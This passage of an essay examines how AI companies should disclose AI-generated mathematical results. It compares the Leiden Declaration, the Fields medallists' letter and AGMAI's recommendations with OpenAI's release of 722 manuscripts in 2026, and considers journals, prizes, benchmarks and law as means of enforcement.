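| DeepMind's strategic papers, six months | Google, to stay ahead | The end of the embargo, if reviewers approve | The whole paper |

HAWK and the lattice papers pass easily. The strategic papers have an end date but fail the first question, because the six-month delay makes nobody outside Google safer. If the reports about unflattering results are true, the strategic papers also fail the fourth. Google may still be entitled to wait, but it shouldn't call the delay a safety measure.

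Withholding the weaknesses is acceptable on the first question but not on the second. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this by publishing a date on which they will name the affected algorithms, without revealing anything about the mathematics. If they needed more time, they could ask for it publicly and give a reason, as a software maker has to do on day 90.

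## Rules proposed for AI labs and how far they are followed

Software makers know about the 90-day deadline before anybody reports a flaw to them, but mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about what the rules should be for AI companies that solve mathematical problems. Four texts from that year are relevant to how a company should announce a result. Their proposals are quite different, and only AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September are specific enough to check a release against.

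### What the four texts ask for

The *Leiden Declaration* of 2 June grew out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others in September 2025. Most of its advice is for mathematicians. They should disclose the AI tools and computing they used, search for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and say so in the paper if they can't trace them. The human authors remain responsible for correctness. One reason for this care, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, is that AI systems make errors that are hard to spot.

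The declaration asks much less of companies. It says that when they work with mathematicians, they should meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues and let employees speak openly about company policy. The declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no formal say in corporate decisions, so it directs most of its demands at people who might listen.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners published a letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that AI companies have made it an end in itself. They also complain that companies announce solutions "in a rush", without time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes growing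 alarm among mathematicians. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the letter by 22 September. But it contains no rule about what a company should publish or when, so endorsing it doesn't indicate which rules a person would accept.

The last text, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), came from a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October. It is mainly about how universities should reward people. The participants want mathematics to stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, especially if an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. They would give more credit to people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, and to those whose partial progress an AI system has overtaken. If universities did this, a mathematician would have less to lose by waiting while a rival published,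 but a company would have almost as much reason to hurry as before, because it doesn't need a university post.

The Harvard participants also say that authors should collectively understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if a computer has checked the proof. A company could not meet that standard if none of its staff understood the proof. AGMAI shares this ideal but also sets rules for companies that fall short of it.

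### How AGMAI came about

After the medallists' letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. The group went public on 21 September, the day OpenAI disclosed that it had solved more than 100 open problems. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the solutions.

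The nine members come from different camps. Martin Hairer had signed the letter, Timothy Gowers had declined to, and Ulrike Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union, which had endorsed the declaration from Leiden. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), Hairer admits that nine people are still not a representative sample. He writes that no outsiders take part in the group's conversations, that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides its legal and technical support, and that members have signed nothing restricting what they say in public beyond the usual duty of confidentiality.

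Gowers has disclosed that he has friends or acquaintances in OpenAI's mathematics group, has had early access to some models, typically a few days before release, and gets free access to the Pro versions. OpenAI has never paid him. These benefits are small, and readers can take them into account because he disclosed them.

AGMAI's main weakness is that it has no power. Hairer expects companies to try to turn its statements to their advantage and acknowledges that they can ignore its advice. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that if AI companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them. This is a fair point about the companies' motives, but Hairer argues that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can't complain about bad releases. Published rules are also useful when a company ignores them, because outsiders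 can see which ones it has broken.

### AGMAI's recommendations

The group first asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It says a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations. That could mean less than half, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI wants that person to follow normal practice: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. The more detailed rules are for results that nobody yet understands. The company should do the following:

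1. **Search the literature.** It should cite whoever first published an idea in the proof, even if the model found the idea independently.
2. **Make the proof readable.** A model should rewrite it as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
3. **Use an independent repository.** No AI company should control it. It should give each paper a permanent identifier and record every change, and preferably allow comments.
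4. **Show how the model was used.** The company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
5. **Provide a formal proof as far as possible.** If this would take too long, the company should state which parts a computer has checked.
6. **Report the failures.** For each solution, it should explain how AI came to be used on that problem. If it releases many results together, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.
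7. **Pay for people to understand the results.** Existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend the money.

The literature search would probably have caught the missing citation in OpenAI's sphere-packing paper that August. AGMAI doesn't accept the excuse that models write badly or miss sources. It says a company whose model can't reach the usual standard should get as close as it can and then support the mathematicians who finish the work.

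Prompts matter because they can contain much of the solution. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved a conjecture about knots. If the prompt was "Prove this conjecture", the model had to find a strategy itself, but a person had already found one if the prompt was "Turn the knot into a graph, colour its edges and show that three colours are never enough". The finished proof might be identical in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it who had the main idea.

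For formal proofs, AGMAI wants a separate file with the exact statement, so that a program can confirm that the code proves it. The group also suggests machine-readable notes linking statements in the paper to those in the code, which would make it much easier to find papers whose Lean code proves something other than the main theorem.

### Publish as soon as possible, with the papers

None of these rules sets a waiting period. AGMAI wants companies to release significant results "as soon as possible", and it complained that OpenAI's statement of 21 September announced results without the papers.

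An embargo works differently because it restricts when a company can announce a result. Suppose a company finishes a proof on Monday and posts it on Wednesday with the prompts, the code and a list of failed attempts. The timing would be acceptable under AGMAI, but it would break an embargo that contest organisers had set until the following Monday, however good the papers were. If the company instead waited until that following Monday and announced the proof without publishing it, it would comply with the embargo but not with AGMAI.

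The difference comes from who benefits from the delay. The olympiad organisers wanted attention for their students, who lost nothing if the public learned of an AI score a week later. A mathematician working on a problem that a model has already solved wastes another week of work for every week the solution stays secret.

AGMAI's rule still allows some delay, because a literature search and a readable paper take time, but it sets no limit. A company could hold a result for six months and claim that it was still revising the paper. A fixed limit, such as 30 days from the first complete proof, would make this harder, with an exception for results that could endanger people. Only the company would know when the 30 days began, unless it had published a hash of the proof.

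The Leiden declaration is less clear about timing. It calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. Peer review can take a year or more, and if companies had to wait for it before announcing a result, mathematicians would spend that time working on solved problems. For a result with a formal proof, it seems better to follow AGMAI's approach and release it immediately with enough material for others to check. Journals can still review the paper afterwards.

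### Objections to the rules

Several critics question whether human understanding deserves so much weight. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and no individual can fully understand the original proof that classified the finite simple groups. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done with a satellite receiver. He thinks that if a machine can solve a celebrated problem with enough computing power, the problem was less difficult than people had believed, and that learning this is also a discovery.

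Nguyen works for a company that competes to solve such problems, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It is a good argument against keeping a proof from the public until people understand it. It is weaker against AGMAI, which lets companies publish a proof that nobody understands and asks them to help people understand it afterwards. Even someone who only wants to use a theorem benefits from a clear statement of it.

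In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal and problem-solving only a means to it. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems and others do the reverse, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. Someone who mainly wants answers would presumably prefer that a company release results quickly, while someone who mainly wants insight might accept a delay in return for a better paper. Less than two weeks later, Gowers was one of the nine people who recommended both speed and support for understanding.

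Some of the criticism is about the mathematicians' own record. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, accepts that AI companies rush their announcements. But in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) he disputes the medallists' claim that their profession nurtures students and ideas with great care. One of his examples is Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize. When she looked for a job after her doctorate, people told her that universities did not hire women. He also notes that the medallists apologised for releasing their letter too quickly to consult others.

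Even if all of this is true, the rules can still be right, including the one that a paper should cite its sources. People whom a profession has treated badly are among those who most need the citations. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appeared alongside Nguyen's, finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing papers when universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number they publish. He wanted the medallists to propose changes to those rewards, as the Harvard participants did five weeks later.

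The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, suggested in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow the ethics of experimental science and explain in detail how they got their results. He argued that others could then learn the method, disputes over priority would be easier to settle, and journals could treat a proof from a one-line prompt differently from one that took original human work.

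Readers of Woit's blog raised doubts. One pointed out that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to document how an idea came to them. Another noted that outsiders couldn't repeat the work without the model itself, and a third that descriptions of experiments are seldom detailed enough for most readers to repeat them either. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to know how people were using these tools, and was not asking for reproducibility.

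The comparison with human authors is incomplete because the company is also making a claim about its model, which it often hopes to sell. A mathematician doesn't usually have a commercial interest in how an idea came about.

### The request to stop using unreleased models

AGMAI's most demanding request, which comes before all its rules for release, is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AGMAI fears what it calls a "two-tier system", in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else.

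OpenAI has declined, arguing that it has to test internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for scientists. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly. A company does need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and hard mathematics is a useful test. But OpenAI could measure the model's ability on problems with known but unpublished solutions, as First Proof does, instead of problems that other people are still trying to solve, sometimes for a thesis.

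Unpublished solutions are scarce, though, and testing a model against them doesn't show whether it can go beyond what people know. A company could make a smaller concession by giving outside mathematicians access to the model on the day it publishes the results. The mathematicians could then try the problems the model failed to solve, and the company's head start would last months rather than indefinitely.

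### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

A week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, all from the internal model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The company said it had drawn on the group's advice, so its release can be compared with each recommendation.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | How far it complied |
|---|---|---|
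| Prompt release | Published the papers 15 days after announcing that it had results | Mostly |
| Literature search | Gave each paper its own citation details and promised better references in future releases | Unclear, but OpenAI saw room for improvement |
| Readable papers | Published manuscripts and promised clearer ones in future | Partly |
| Independent repository | Used its own GitHub page, with old versions kept public | No, except for the record of changes |
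| Model, prompts and reasoning | Identified an "internal frontier model" and published ten summaries of its reasoning | Partly |
| Time and cost | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | Partly |
| Formal proofs | Supplied Lean code for about 45% of the papers | Partly |
| Failed attempts | Disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems | Mostly |
| Money for understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |
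| No tests on unreleased models | Said that such tests remain important | No |

The 45% figure comes from the Xena Project, the blog where Kevin Buzzard also writes, and leaves about 400 papers without Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of these papers might contain errors, which it promised to fix quickly. Constantin reports that a mathematician who worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that people had properly checked all the results.

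On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The online folder for one of the three papers has 18 September in its name, so OpenAI probably had that paper for more than two weeks before releasing it.

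Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, and another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, bringing the total to about 2.4%. That rate would be good for a journal, but it counts only the faults found in four days, when few of the papers can have had a careful reader. The withdrawals also show that errors in a large release can spread from one paper to others, so a company with limited time should first check the papers that others depend on.

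OpenAI handled the withdrawals well, naming the error and listing the three papers in its public history file.

The most useful thing OpenAI disclosed is the figure of 4,000 problems. The 372 results amount to about 9% of that total, but some are only partial progress, so the share of problems solved completely is lower. AGMAI also asked about problems of comparable difficulty. If 2,000 of the 4,000 were famous questions that nobody expected the model to solve, its success rate on the rest was closer to 19%. If 2,000 were minor questions that the model solved easily and OpenAI left out as uninteresting, readers can learn little from the total about its performance on the hard ones. Readers need at least a rough breakdown by difficulty.

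The computing figure has a similar problem, because OpenAI's average of three hours covers only attempts that produced a result, and failed attempts may have taken just as long. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, the model used 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 results. Anyone deciding whether to try the same approach on a new problem should plan for the larger figure.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Publishing the prompts would be the obvious way to support this claim, and collecting them should have been easy if nearly every paper had only one. The company's announcement lists the reasoning summaries, computing estimates and attempt statistics that it published, but doesn't mention prompts. OpenAI did identify two results that had not followed its standard procedure. For one of them, about the zeros of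 the Riemann zeta function, a person had edited the write-up to make it easier to read. Admitting such exceptions makes the claim about the other papers more believable.

AGMAI's members called the release the beginning of the work. That fits what they had asked for, since most of the papers still need somebody to understand them. In *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026), Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, says that mathematicians should not let human knowledge of the subject "only be stored in machines". OpenAI's promise of workshops addresses this, but AGMAI wanted institutions outside the company to choose what to fund. A company might choose the results that made its model look best. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the remaining complaint,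 that researchers have the proofs but not the model.

### Releases by Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to significantly affect mathematics, so the same standards can be applied to OpenAI's rivals. The Riemann proof that Alpöge released in November fully meets the recommendation on formal proofs, but not those on readable papers and records of how the model was used.

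In September, a commenter on Woit's blog had already accused Alpöge of releasing earlier results by Claude without prompts or transcripts. The commenter was anonymous, but the complaint suggests that people who wanted more openness from OpenAI would not be satisfied with Anthropic's practice either.

Google DeepMind's entry in First Proof in February met the recommendation on failures almost automatically, because the organisers had fixed the list of problems. When outsiders design a test, the company has fewer facts to disclose and fewer chances to leave one out, which is a reason to prefer such tests.

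### What could enforce the rules

So far the main pressure has been public criticism, which seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's release came only 25 days after the medallists' letter and included failure counts and a version history, which the August papers had lacked. OpenAI might have done some of this anyway, since it had already announced the results and could not withhold them indefinitely without embarrassment. It also followed only some of the recommendations. Cost explains its refusal to stop testing unreleased models, but not the lack of an independent repository, which would have cost very little.

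Journals have less power over AI companies than over academics. They can require every author to disclose AI use, and the Leiden document suggests that results from automated methods might also need a human description of the main argument or an outside review before submission. A company that posts its papers on its own page can ignore such requirements. But its academic collaborators usually can't, because they need publications, and a journal could refuse a joint paper whose authors won't release the prompts.

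Prize bodies also have little leverage over AI labs. The Clay Mathematics Institute could require full records before considering a solution, but OpenAI did not want the Navier–Stokes prize. The requirement would matter more to an individual mathematician using AI, for whom the $1 million prize would be a stronger incentive.

Benchmark owners are in a stronger position because a company can't award itself a verified score. ARC Prize can insist on labels for each test setup, and the organisers of the AI olympiad already refuse medals to models that the public can't use. The same approach could work for open problems if a respected group kept a list of AI results that met AGMAI's recommendations. Reporters could then ask why a new announcement wasn't on the list. The list would lose its value if the group depended on AI companies for money, or if companies could get headlines just as easily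 without being on it.

Securities and consumer law could deal with some false claims. In the United States, a company may not mislead investors about important facts in connection with a sale of shares, or deceive consumers about a product. These laws fit best when a company advertises a score from one version of a model and sells another, as Meta did with Llama 4, although Meta disclosed the difference in the small print. They are a poor fit for a failure to cite a paper from 2016, since knowing about it would have changed few investors' or customers' decisions. Leaving out the number of attempts is an intermediate case. It could make a true statement misleading, but a court would have to be convinced that the number mattered to buyers. These cases also take years, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably more useful than a verdict.

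Some mathematicians doubt that they have any leverage over AI companies. One commenter on Woit's blog calculated that even a boycott by every academic would barely reduce the companies' income. Another replied that the companies sell a general tool for building things, and that businesses may hesitate to buy one from a supplier that might use what it learns to compete with them. Drug companies, which spend more than mathematicians, would worry about this at least as much.

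Contracts could address that worry. In *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), three German mathematicians compare the danger to front-running in finance, in which a broker uses knowledge of a client's planned purchase to buy shares first and profit when the price rises. They want AI providers to keep customers' unpublished work separate from the providers' own research, with barriers that independent auditors can inspect, and to get customers' explicit consent before using the work for training. A university could demand such terms when it renews its licence and sue if the provider broke them. With such terms in place, auditors could have examined whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts helped to train OpenAI's model.
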